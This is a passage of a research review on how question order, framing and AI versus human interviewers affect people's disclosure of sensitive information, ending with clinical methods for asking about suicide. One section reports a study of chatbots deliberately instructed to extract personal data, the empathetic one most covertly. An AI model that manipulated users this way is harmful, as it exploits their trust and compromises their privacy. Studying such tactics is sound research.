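| Decline to answer | 6 | 10 |

Starting with mild questions gets more answers (94 versus 90), but starting with intrusive ones gets more admissions. Which order a researcher would recommend therefore depends on whether they count answers or admissions.

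False answers are common enough to make this possible. Lancelot Miltgen and Smith (2019) report that in some demographic groups, more than three-quarters of people say they have given inaccurate information when asked for personal data. Themistocleous and colleagues told participants to decline a question rather than lie, which may have reduced lying. The idea that the two orders have opposite effects on answers and admissions is conjecture, since neither team compared both measures with the truth.

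A ceiling effect is a less promising explanation. Answer rates among the UK participants were around 90%, perhaps because the researchers were paying them, so there was little room for more disclosure. But a ceiling can only shrink a difference between two orders, not reverse it. It could still hide a benefit of falling order on the mild questions. If nearly everyone answers those in any order, the average difference between orders mostly reflects the intrusive ones.

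The option to decline could matter in a similar way. It lets wary people refuse to answer rather than lie, so an order that makes people wary will produce more refusals. Neither a refusal nor a denial counts as an admission, which means that offering the option would change the number of admissions only if some people who would otherwise have admitted something declined instead. That could happen, but nobody has shown that it happens more in one order than in the other.

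The apparent asker is a stronger candidate, because there is experimental evidence that the setting changes what people admit. In one experiment, John and colleagues posted a survey called "Test Your Ethics" on a *New York Times* blog, and 890 readers took part. Half said directly whether they had done various things. The other half rated how unethical each behaviour was, using one scale if they had done it and another if they had not, so the admission seemed almost incidental. On average, people admitted to 19% of the intrusive behaviours when asked directly and 24% when asked indirectly. For cheating on a tax return, the figures were 12.9% and 21.7%. Admissions did not differ significantly for the milder questions.

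In other experiments, the same researchers varied the look of the website. People admitted more on an unprofessional-looking site than on a professional one, although observers rated the unprofessional site as less secure. When the researchers raised privacy concerns at the start, the look of the site no longer affected how much people admitted.

DataACC may have raised privacy concerns from the first page by introducing itself as a company that acquires personal information. Study 2c showed that thinking about privacy alters the effect of order, so the anchoring that favours falling order may have been weak in the UK experiment. Rising order could then have done better for other reasons, such as putting people at ease. This explanation fits the evidence better than a ceiling effect or the option to decline, but it is still conjecture because nobody has tested both orders with both kinds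 of asker.

A chatbot's introduction might matter for the same reason, so an assistant that opens with a long privacy notice may need a different question order from one that opens with a friendly greeting. This doesn't justify removing the notice. John and colleagues found that cues can make people disclose more even when the actual danger is greater, and a friendly greeting does nothing to protect the user's data.

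The last possible explanation is that attitudes to privacy changed between the two papers, which came out 15 years apart. But the UK data are probably much older than their publication date, because the 2016 thesis describes the same 18 questions, 27 versions and fictional company. If the data come from that time, the experiments were only a few years apart, and attitudes would have had to change quickly.

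The early versions also show that the prediction changed. *Examining the combined effects of questionnaire-design factors that influence the voluntary disclosure*, an undated summary by Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and Smith of what looks like the same experiment, lists the hypothesis about order as "not supported" because the results agreed with Moon rather than with Acquisti and colleagues. The 2026 paper, however, presents rising order as its hypothesis. The result therefore does not count as a successful prediction, though it is somewhat reassuring that the researchers did not simply find what they had first expected.

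### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One experiment could test most of these explanations. Researchers would assign people at random to rising, falling or random order. They would also present the questions as coming from a data company to half the participants and as a casual quiz to the other half, and show only some people the option to decline. For each question, they would record whether the person admitted the behaviour, denied it, declined to answer or had already left. The researchers should be able to check the answers to at least some questions against records, like the graduates' poor grades in the comparison of telephone and web surveys.

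If the choice of measure explains the conflict, starting with mild questions should get more answers and starting with intrusive ones should get more admissions, even in the same sample. If the asker explains it, starting with intrusive questions should work better in the quiz, and starting with mild ones should work better with the data company. If the option to decline explains it, starting with mild questions should lose its advantage when people can't decline. The period is harder to test, because someone would have to repeat the original experiments with their original wording.

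Answers to the most intrusive question would be particularly informative. If mild questions warm people up, more people should admit to the behaviour it asks about when it comes last. But if people judge the question against the milder ones before it, it should seem more intrusive, and fewer people should admit to the behaviour. An average over all the questions could hide either result.

Such an experiment would have to be large. For a single yes-or-no question, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in admissions from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,100 people for each question order. Detecting that the effect of order is five points larger with one asker than with another requires about four times as many people in total.

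The researchers should also ask people how they felt. In Themistocleous's thesis, participants rated their discomfort, embarrassment and awkwardness after the 18 questions. A designer would need those ratings for each question order.

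## What people tell chatbots, and when they tell too much

The experiments on rising and falling order mostly used forms. Unlike a form, a chatbot replies, and many of its users believe that no person is reading what they write. Both facts can change what people reveal, regardless of question order. A designer therefore needs to know how people behave with a machine interviewer before trying to isolate the effect of question order in a chat.

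### Why people may tell a machine more

Of the three things that make a question sensitive, a machine should help most with embarrassment, because it doesn't look disapproving or repeat the story to mutual friends. It should help less with intrusiveness, since a question about sex still pries into someone's private life when a machine asks it. It may even increase the risk of exposure, because a chat leaves a complete transcript.

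In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this idea with an on-screen animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled it and others that a person did. People who thought they were talking to a computer reported being less afraid to disclose and trying less hard to make a good impression, and they showed sadness more openly. The experiment predates today's language models, and it measured willingness to disclose, not whether the disclosures were true.

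Plain computer forms have a similar effect. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 studies from 1969 to 1994 and found that people disclosed more when a computer asked the questions. The increase was larger when the comparison was a face-to-face interview, when the information was sensitive, and when the respondents were medical or psychiatric patients. It was smaller in the later studies but had not disappeared.

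People also admit more undesirable behaviour on computer questionnaires than on paper ones, so the lack of a human interviewer can't be the whole explanation. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, found this by pooling 460 comparisons covering 125,672 people. The difference was larger when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when people answered individually. Adding a recorded voice did not increase disclosure further.

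Both reviews count more disclosure as an improvement, and both are about questionnaires. A language model that replies "That sounds really hard" is more like a listener than a form is, so some of the embarrassment may return. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for topics such as money and sexuality, where people may try to look good in front of a human. It also suggests using them where follow-up questions are not pivotal and emotion is not central. A conversation about abuse is sensitive enough, but emotion and follow-up questions matter a great deal in it.

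### Easier to tell, but with less detail

People who agree to talk to an AI interviewer seem fairly comfortable with it. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025), a language-model system phoned 104 members of an American survey panel. Human interviewers later called people who had answered at least one question, and most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human. This is weak evidence, because only 24 people took part in the second round of follow-up calls and some of the researchers had built the system. The follow-up calls also left out people who had hung up during the introduction, when the system identified itself as an AI. In the second round of the survey, 29 of the 70 people who picked up the phone hung up at that stage.

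In the same survey, only 57% of the people who started a 123-question version finished it. A sensitive question at the very end would have missed the other 43%.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AI and human interviewers more directly. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with a small language model or with a trained but non-expert interviewer, and told them which it was. Both followed the same guide, which asked about times when the students had needed help with their studies. Students answered 31 questions on average with the AI and 14 with a human. They wrote 65% more in total for the AI but less per answer (112 characters compared with 150), though the difference in answer length was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Raters found the answers about equally specific, but a study this small could easily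 have missed a moderate advantage for the human interviewers.

Speed explains much of the difference in the number of questions. The human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, and the model took about 3. The guide originally ended with a third topic, asking for help and not getting it, but the researchers dropped it after three days because the human interviewers rarely reached it. A fast interviewer can therefore leave a sensitive question until later with less risk of running out of time, at least with people who have agreed to a half-hour session.

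Five of the 20 students with the AI pressed a button to skip questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 with a human did. Guven and colleagues count this against the AI. They suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, that students may have treated the chat as a survey, or that the AI's follow-up questions became repetitive. If politeness is the reason, the skips are partly a good sign for sensitive questions, because someone who feels free to skip a question has less reason to answer it falsely, but the topic was too mild to test this.

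Voice interviews with a language model suggest a similar trade-off between comfort and detail. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, 5 of 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. Some also made less effort, and one "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper". The model did little to draw out fuller answers, asking for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns. These interviews were about using AI tools, so they don't show that people would be equally open about something they badly want to hide.

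The model also didn't always follow the researchers' instruction to ask one question at a time. Of its turns that contained a question, 28.7% contained at least two, and students frequently answered only the first. This could matter more with sensitive topics. If an assistant asks, "How much do you drink, and do you take anything else?", a user who takes cocaine can answer only the part about drinking, and whoever reads the record may assume there was nothing else to tell.

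Asking for more detail is only a partial solution, because the most reserved people may dislike it most. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a study of AI interviewers, examined the interviews that participants rated least comfortable and found that people who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable discussing sensitive topics, such as discrimination, in detail. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only eight human transcripts per AI interviewer.

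The missing detail matters more in some settings than in others. In health screening, a truthful "yes" to a gate question is useful on its own. A researcher who wants to understand how someone came to use drugs needs much more than that, and may not get it from an interviewer that makes drug use easy to admit but rarely gets people to elaborate.

### Randomising the order in a chatbot

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports one of the few experiments to randomise order in a chatbot. The 127 participants, Americans recruited online, each chatted with a bot twice, about 24 hours apart. In one session, the bot asked four factual questions about hobbies and tastes, such as favourite books. In the other, it asked four emotional questions about loneliness and relationships, including whether past losses still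 caused pain. Half the participants had the emotional session first. Both sessions opened with small talk, and the conversations typically lasted about three minutes.

The researchers also varied how the bot described itself. It told 63 people that it was a friendly stranger that would forget the conversation. It told the other 64 that it was a companion that would remember everything and get to know them, and in the second session it displayed the first chat above the new one. The conversation followed a script, except for short acknowledgements written by the language model GPT-4o.

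After each session, participants rated how comfortable they had felt disclosing things, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Bot and order | Comfort, first session | Comfort, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Companion, emotional questions first | 5.20 | 5.69 |
| Companion, factual questions first | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| Stranger, emotional questions first | 5.92 | 6.11 |
| Stranger, factual questions first | 5.66 | 6.04 |

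When the emotional questions came first, people were significantly less comfortable answering them for the companion (5.20) than for the stranger (about 5.9). When the emotional questions came second, the ratings did not differ significantly (5.87 for the companion and 6.04 for the stranger). People who got the factual questions first also enjoyed the emotional session more with the companion than with the stranger (5.70 and 4.77) and had a stronger desire to continue (5.24 and 4.27).

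Participants' comments fit the idea that disclosure should be gradual. One companion user said "safe/easy" topics such as books and music had helped, and that they might have been less open if the bot had started with questions about social connections. Another, who started with the emotional questions, would have preferred something less personal.

The numbers support rising order less firmly than the comments do. The gap in comfort between the two bots shrank from about 0.72 to 0.17 points when the emotional questions came second, but that could easily be chance. The change has a p-value of about 0.19, by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations that assumes 32 people in each group. Comparing companion users alone is more useful for a designer. Their comfort with the emotional questions was 5.20 when these came first and 5.87 when they came second, a difference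 with a p-value of about 0.06 by the same rough method. An effect of that size is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

The design also mixes the effect of question order with the effect of familiarity with the bot. Participants who got the emotional questions second had already talked to the bot once, and average comfort across the whole sample rose from 5.66 in the first session to 5.92 in the second. People may be more comfortable in a second session whatever the first one was about. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group that discussed emotional topics on both days.

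With the stranger, order made little difference to how comfortable people felt with the emotional questions (5.92 when they came first and 6.04 when they came second). The mild opening disappointed some people. After the bot had promised to forget everything, one participant said that its questions covered "nothing that I would consider a secret". A bot's introduction creates expectations about what it will ask, so the best opening question may depend on that introduction.

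Self-rated honesty did not differ significantly between the two bots or between the two kinds of question, averaging between 6.3 and 6.7 out of 7 in every group. Order could still affect honesty, because scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. People who have lied also have a reason to deny it, and most of the cheaters in Höglinger and Jann's prediction game denied it. People can also hold things back without considering themselves dishonest. One companion user described keeping some answers about personal relationships vague, and someone who does that could still agree with the statement "I talked honestly about myself to the chatbot."

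Cox and colleagues counted the words people wrote but did not read the conversations, so they don't know what people revealed. People who got the emotional questions first wrote an average of 83 words for the stranger and 66 for the companion, a difference that was not significant. An answer's length doesn't show whether it is true or how sensitive it is.

Some of the comfort with the stranger also came from a false belief that the conversation was not saved. The bot had told participants this, but the researchers logged every message to fix technical problems and count words. One participant felt free to be honest because their thoughts "were not collected and saved". The researchers chose not to look at the messages, but another operator could make the same promise and read them all.

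### How people come to reveal too much

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots they had built to extract personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 bots, made by pairing each of three freely available language models with each of four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary assistant. The others produced a blunt bot that openly asked for personal data, a helpful bot that answered the user's request before asking, and an empathetic bot that also offered emotional support. Participants could talk about anything and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

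All three extractive bots obtained significantly more personal data than the ordinary assistant. The blunt and helpful bots obtained the most, and the empathetic bot obtained less. People shared their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health and income less often. The researchers also tested a form that offered a more personal chat in return for data. Only 24% of people gave any data on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the extractive bots. But people saw the form before the conversation, when they had received nothing yet, so the chat format alone doesn't explain the difference.

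People rated the blunt and helpful bots as riskier for their privacy than the ordinary assistant or the empathetic bot, and one person felt "like I was being interrogated". Discomfort with the questions appeared in 33.6% of conversations with the blunt bot and 19% of those with the helpful one. Nobody reported this discomfort with the empathetic bot, though a few people found its human-like stories artificial. Trust in the empathetic bot did not differ significantly from trust in the ordinary assistant.

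The empathetic bot also got more truthful answers. For a sample of people who said they had given false data, Zhan and colleagues checked the conversations against the recruitment platform's records. They confirmed false details from 40 people, of whom 16 had talked to the blunt bot, 17 to the helpful bot, 4 to the empathetic bot and 3 to the ordinary assistant. The three extractive bots asked for personal data about equally often, so the empathetic bot's low number is not just a result of asking less. However, the records covered only facts such as age, gender and employment, so the check is weak evidence about honesty on more sensitive matters.

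In this experiment, more honesty was worse for the users. People gave a false name or age to protect themselves from a bot they distrusted. Far fewer seem to have felt they needed to with the empathetic bot, although it was also instructed to collect their data. A designer who judges a sequence of questions by comfort, trust and truthful answers could rate a bot like this one highly. The designer can use those measures to tell whether a sequence works, but not whether users would have agreed to it if they had fully understood its purpose.

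The blunt chatbot collected more data than the empathetic one, so making a chatbot colder would not solve the problem. Users of the blunt chatbot were more suspicious, but many answered anyway. The larger of the two Llama models in the study also collected more than the smaller models. It sometimes asked several personal questions in quick succession, and people noticed that it requested too much information, but they did not rate it as a greater privacy risk.

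Relevant questions seem to have been one of the main things that put people at ease. One person who asked the helpful bot for advice on changing jobs expected questions about their skills, but it asked for their name and age. The empathetic bot's questions followed more naturally from what people had just said, so they seemed relevant. But an assistant can ask a question that fits the conversation without needing the answer.

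A sequence that builds comfort could weaken people's judgment in other ways too. When questions gradually become more personal, users may compare each one with the last instead of with what they would have agreed to at the start. They also decide about one answer at a time, while the risk accumulates. A town, an employer and a rare illness may each seem harmless, but together they can identify one person. People also reasonably take warmth and patience as signs of goodwill in a stranger, but a program can produce both without effort, and neither indicates where the transcript goes. These mechanisms are plausible, but none of the experiments here measured whether people's judgment got worse during a conversation.

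*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from 100,342 real conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had shared through public links. The study's software, which used a language model, flagged private details in about 8% of the conversations. In the long conversations that contained such details, 60% of the details came in the last quarter of the user's messages, and 12% to 15% in each earlier quarter.

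Mollaeefar and colleagues found that private details often come late in long chats, but their study does not show why. They suggest that users gradually lose awareness of privacy, but that should produce a steady climb in disclosure, and the figures are almost flat until the last quarter. People may instead supply some details when a task is nearly finished, such as the name and address on a job application. Users mostly led these conversations, so the pattern is not an effect of question order. The software's results also matched those of human experts on only 77.5% of a test sample.

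### Identifying details in the easy questions

Warm-up questions can cause over-disclosure even when they are not embarrassing. *Disclose with Care* describes an experiment in which a language-model chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. The chatbot first asked about their education and current job, and ended by asking whether they had hidden their use of AI. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely, and another could not edit it at all. A third group could edit it with software that highlighted identifying details and offered to replace them with a placeholder or something vaguer, such as "local school district" for the name of the district.

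People who edited with the software's help removed 41.2% of the identifying details. Among people who edited without help, the number of identifying details rose by 2.6%, because some added information. The final transcripts contained 0.107 identifying details per message when people edited with the software, 0.259 when they edited without help and 0.247 when they did not edit. Ratings of the answers' relevance, clarity and specificity did not differ significantly between the groups.

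Editing probably explains only part of the difference between the groups. If editing removed 41.2% of the private details and left 0.107 per message, the assisted group had about 0.18 per message before editing, which is still fewer than the group that could not edit. People in the assisted group knew in advance that an AI would check their transcripts for private details, which may have made them more careful. The groups may also have differed by chance.

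The assisted group made most of its edits near the beginning. People changed 47.6% of their messages about education, roughly 15% of those about their current job and 13% of those about using AI in interviews. For each of the later questions, including the one about hidden use, they changed no more than 2.3%. This makes sense because the software looked for names, places and dates, which people mention when they talk about their background.

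The most embarrassing answer and the most identifying one can come at opposite ends of a conversation. If someone names their employer in the second minute and admits to deceiving an interviewer in the fifteenth, others can trace the admission to them. Questions about school and work feel harmless, so they come early when questions are ordered from least to most sensitive. If an assistant needs a warm-up, asking about favourite books or music would usually be safer than asking about a former school.

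The people who had revealed the most identifying details removed the smallest share of them. Those in the lowest quarter started with an average of 3.5 details and removed 62% of them, while those in the highest quarter started with 13.3 and removed 36%. After editing, the highest quarter still had about eight or nine details left, more than twice as many as the lowest quarter had started with.

### What permission, purpose and deletion can repair

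Asking permission before a sensitive question lets users refuse before they start to answer. The skips in the experiment by Guven and colleagues suggest that some people will refuse a machine when given the chance. But after ten minutes of friendly conversation, the friendliness may influence users' decision to agree as much as it influences their answers. Asking at the outset avoids that problem, but users can't yet foresee what they will be tempted to say. An assistant could ask at both points, though nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces regret. Permission also doesn't limit where an answer goes unless users know where it will go when they agree.

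A stated purpose helps users judge whether a question is necessary. Someone who knows that a chatbot is asking their age to work out a safe dose can decide whether that is a good reason, and can object when it asks for their employer. However, reasons can persuade people to answer, as they did in the DataACC experiment. A reason protects users only if it is true and comes before the answer. The participants in Zhan and colleagues' experiment learned the real purpose afterwards, which let them withdraw their data but could not help them decide what to say.

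People can edit out details they regret sharing, but only if they notice them. In the transcript experiment, people who edited without help did not reduce their identifying details overall, yet they felt about as much in control as those who had the software's help (3.92 and 4.08 out of 5). Feeling in control is therefore poor evidence of being protected. Editing can also make answers less honest. Some people in the free-editing group changed their answers, for example by giving a different year, and a researcher who sees only the final version can't tell whether they were correcting the answer or disguising it.

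People can delete only the copies they control. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT through their own accounts and then sent the researchers the interview. The researchers could remove identifying details from what they received, but they could not control what the platform stored or for how long. Even in the transcript experiment, the answers had passed through OpenAI's models before anyone could edit them, under terms that allowed storage for up to 30 days. Public links are even harder to undo. Search engines had indexed many of the conversations that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied, and web archives had preserved them.

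Removing names may not be enough either. Zhan and colleagues had permission to publish their participants' conversations in anonymised form but decided against it. They could replace an address with a placeholder, but a determined reader might still identify someone from a sequence of jobs, dates and promotions. Deletion also can't undo what somebody has already done with the information, for example if a manager has read about an employee's drug use and acted on it.

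## When to ask about suicide

An assistant can put off most sensitive questions with little harm to the user, but a user who is thinking about suicide may need help the same night. Some clinicians work towards the subject through the patient's distress and hopelessness, while others ask about suicide in plain words as soon as they notice a warning sign. Almost everything known about either practice comes from clinicians and questionnaires, and little of it is about timing. McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016) noted in *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts* that there was considerable evidence on what to assess but little on how to ask.

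### Two ways into the subject

In the gradual approach, the sleep assistant would ask how bad the nights have been, then how the next few months look to the user, and only then about suicide. A question that follows from what the user has just said may be easier to answer. In *Suicide Assessment Part 2* (Psychiatric Times, 2009), the psychiatrist Shawn Christopher Shea describes two ways to ask about suicide. In normalisation, the clinician mentions that people in similar pain sometimes think of killing themselves and asks whether the patient has had such thoughts. In shame attenuation, the clinician refers only to the patient's own pain and asks whether it has ever led to thoughts of suicide. If the patient says no, Shea suggests asking once more, this time about fleeting thoughts.

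The main reason to ask directly is that people often don't raise the subject themselves. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested language-based models that estimate how much support people need from their written answers. The estimates improved significantly when people had also answered an explicit question about suicide. Part of that gain came from the benchmark, which was based on therapists' ratings of each person's need for support, made just after they had assessed suicidality. Waiting for patients to speak up also seems to fail in hospitals. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish study of people who had died by suicide, found that only 24% had any mention of suicidality in their records from specialist care for physical illness over their last two years. About a third saw a doctor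 in such care in their last month, but most had no assessment of suicide risk.

The two practices can be very similar when a patient hints at distress. In a sample interview in the Psychiatric Times article, an elderly widower says that the past two years have sometimes been too much. The clinician acknowledges his loss and, in the next sentence, asks whether he has had thoughts of killing himself, a question as plain as any on a screening form. The practices differ more when the patient gives no hint. A clinician who waits for an opening may never get one, whereas a screening form includes the question for every patient.

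### The CASE approach, step by step

The best-known method for the conversation that follows is the Chronological Assessment of Suicide Events, or CASE. Shea (1998), in *The Chronological Assessment of Suicide Events*, designed it for busy clinicians, who should be able to remember it without notes. Once the subject has come up, the clinician covers four periods in this order:

| Step | Period | What the clinician tries to learn |
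|---|---|---|
| 1. Presenting events | Past 48 hours | What happened, and how close the patient came to acting |
| 2. Recent events | Past two months | What else the patient has considered or prepared, and how much of the day the thoughts take up |
| 3. Past events | Before that | The most serious and most recent attempts, roughly how many there were, and whether the circumstances are similar now |
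| 4. Immediate events | Now and the coming days | Current thoughts and intentions, reasons for living, and what the patient would do if the thoughts came back |

The order starts with the last two days because most patients find it natural to begin there, then works backwards and returns to the present, so it isn't strictly chronological despite the name. Splitting the subject into periods also helps clinicians notice what they have left out. In the third step, they ask only for history that could change what they do next, since a long history could easily fill the whole hour.

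Shea leaves questions about immediate danger until last because patients have by then found that they can talk about suicide with the clinician, and may be more willing to say what they intend to do tonight. This resembles the argument for rising order, except that the warm-up questions are themselves about suicide. The clinician can also watch for a hesitation or a change of expression, which may be the only sign that an attempt is imminent.

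Neither advantage carries over easily to a chatbot. The assistant can't see the user's facial expressions in a text chat. A patient in a consulting room usually stays until the end, but a chat user may leave after the second step, when the assistant knows a good deal about their past two months but not how they are tonight.

Within each period, CASE uses four techniques for getting honest answers, which clinicians also use for subjects such as drugs and violence. The most important is the behavioural incident, a question about a specific fact or about what happened next. A patient asked "Did you come close?" can say "Not really" without quite lying, but "What did you do then?" is harder to answer that way. Behavioural incidents take a lot of time, so Shea reserves them for sensitive subjects.

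A clinician using gentle assumption asks "What other drugs have you tried?" instead of "Have you tried any others?" This makes an admission easier, but the question is leading. Shea warns against using it with patients who want to please the clinician, and with children who may have been abused, because it could create false memories. A chatbot would have to be careful with adults too, since some users agree with whatever a language model suggests.

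Symptom amplification means suggesting high numbers in a question, such as whether thoughts of suicide take up 70%, 80% or 90% of the patient's waking hours. Patients who play down their answer may still report a worrying amount. The high numbers could also inflate some answers through anchoring. The Psychiatric Times article advises against using the technique with people who like to exaggerate.

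The last technique, denial of the specific, is for patients who have said no to a general question. The clinician asks about particular possibilities one at a time and waits for each answer. Shea calls a question that lists several possibilities a "cannon question" and says that patients hear only part of it or answer only one item. Language-model interviewers also tend to combine questions, as the voice interviews with students showed. When the topic is suicide, however, denial of the specific involves naming methods. The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help* lists the effect of discussing methods among the questions research has yet to answer. A chatbot lacks a clinician's judgement about when naming methods is worth the risk, so there is more reason to leave out this technique than any other part of CASE.

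This detail is useful because patients' actions may suggest a different intent from the one they state. The widower in the sample interview says early on that he won't do anything stupid. Later questions about his actions reveal that he had made much more serious preparations two weeks earlier. Shea reconstructed the dialogue for teaching, so it illustrates how CASE should work but doesn't show how often it does.

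### The evidence for CASE

Shea's own training institute, TISA, compiled the main summary of research on the method, *Updated Evidence Base on the CASE Approach* (2025). The summary's most impressive result comes from a 2020 study at a public mental health service in Australia, which followed 604 people who had attempted suicide. Those the service placed on a new care pathway were about 65% as likely to make another attempt as those not on it. Clinicians on the pathway used CASE to ask about suicide, but CASE was only one part of the pathway, and the study can't show how much it contributed.

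A 2024 study also used CASE, with 136 consecutive patients in psychiatric emergencies. Almost 60% reported suicidal thoughts with some planning, markedly more than in earlier research. The researchers, who included Shea, thought CASE might have made the answers more valid. But the study had no comparable group interviewed in another way, so these patients may simply have been more suicidal. TISA also reports that 427 people who attended a day of training rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 4 on average. These ratings show that clinicians like CASE, but they don't measure whether patients become more honest.

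None of these studies randomised the order of the four steps, so the support for that order comes from clinical experience and a plausible argument about trust. Shea describes CASE as one reasonable way to ask, which clinicians should adapt to the patient.

### Fixed gates on the Columbia scale and the ASQ

Screening forms leave much less to judgement. Two of the most common are the Columbia scale and the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Both use gate questions, as Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (2026) and NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool* show:

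| | Columbia screener | ASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 1. Wishing to be dead or not to wake up; 2. Thoughts of killing yourself; 6. Suicidal behaviour | 1. Wishing to be dead; 2. Feeling that you or your family would be better off if you were dead; 3. Thoughts of killing yourself; 4. Any past attempt |
| Answer that opens more questions | "Yes" to question 2 | "Yes" to any of the four |
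| Questions it opens | 3. Thinking about how; 4. Some intention of acting; 5. A worked-out plan | 5. Thoughts of killing yourself right now |

The ASQ and the Columbia screener ask different follow-up questions when a user wishes to be dead but denies any thoughts of killing themselves. On the ASQ, the wish to be dead is enough to prompt the question about whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves right now. On the Columbia screener, the user skips the questions about intention and planning and goes straight to question 6. Everyone gets question 6, so a person who hides their thoughts has another chance to disclose something. For repeated contacts, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Frequent Screener* (2026) drops the question about wishing to be dead and begins with thoughts of killing yourself.

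A gate question can miss people with suicidal thoughts even when everyone answers honestly. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, Millner, Lee and Nock (2015) asked people in an online questionnaire a single yes-or-no question about past suicidal thoughts, then asked everyone more detailed questions, whatever they had answered. Of the 332 people who had said no, about 14% went on to report active suicidal thoughts. Some may have misunderstood the first question, and others may have found a thought easier to recognise when it was described more exactly. A form that stopped at the first "no" would have missed them. The single question also produced false positives, since 8.8% of those who said yes described thoughts that did not meet the usual definition.

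The ASQ does well by the usual standards. In *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012) found that it identified 96.9% of the young emergency patients at risk and correctly cleared 87.6% of the others. But they compared its results with a longer questionnaire that the same patients filled in, so a patient who hid suicidal thoughts on both would have counted as correctly cleared.

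The question about immediate danger comes much earlier in the ASQ, where it is fifth, than in CASE, where it comes at the end. After a positive ASQ screen, a clinician follows up with NIMH's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment* (2024), thanking the patient for speaking up and almost immediately asking about thoughts of killing themselves right now. TISA recommends CASE as a follow-up to the ASQ, so a clinician could reasonably use either order with the same patient. Asking early is probably safer for a chatbot, because its users can leave at any moment, but no trial has compared the two orders.

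### Whether asking does harm

People still put off asking about suicide because they fear the question could plant the idea in someone's head. In a survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. One cancer-care worker interviewed for *Practitioners' perspective* avoided the question for fear of triggering something. Another dismissed this fear on a questionnaire but admitted to it in the interview.

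Research gives little support to the fear that asking about suicide makes people more suicidal. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant harmful effect. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found slight benefits. After exposure to questions or other material about suicide, suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 0.714 times as high. If 5% of unexposed people would have attempted suicide, that odds ratio would mean about 3.6% of exposed people would.

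The Mental Elf breaks the results down by type of comparison, which makes the benefits look less certain:

| Outcome | Same people before and after | Exposed and unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | No increase, and a small decrease after interviews (5,562 people) | No increase, either at once or two days later (3,430 people) |
| Suicidal thoughts | Small decrease (3,699 people) | No difference (7,398 people) |
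| Suicide attempts | Not reported | Fewer attempts among exposed people (5,261 people) |

The decrease in suicidal thoughts appears only in the before-and-after studies. People may join such a study at a bad time and feel better later whatever the researchers ask. The comparison with people who were not asked about suicide is stronger evidence, and it suggests that asking neither increases nor reduces suicidal thoughts on average.

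Other reviews and trials have also found no clear evidence that asking about suicide causes harm. In *What's the harm in asking?*, Cappelli, Polihronis and Cloutier pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked such questions with people who were not. They found no significant effect on distress, self-harm or suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but said more good trials were needed to settle the matter. In a randomised trial in primary care, summarised by Shaughnessy (2012) in *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation*, six questions about suicide did not make depressed patients more likely to feel that life was not worth living. A school trial described in *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* found no increase in suicidal thoughts among students, and those at high risk were no more distressed than similar students who had not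 seen the questions. A more cautious review for the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force found "very limited data" on the first 14 days after screening, with no clear effect in either direction.

Children may be more suggestible than adults, so researchers in a 2026 study gave 192 children aged about 8 to 12 an online version of the ASQ every week or every month for a year. According to National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, the children did not become more likely to report suicidal thoughts over time. However, the study had no unscreened group to compare them with. Among lower-risk children, only 1.6% of screenings were positive, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

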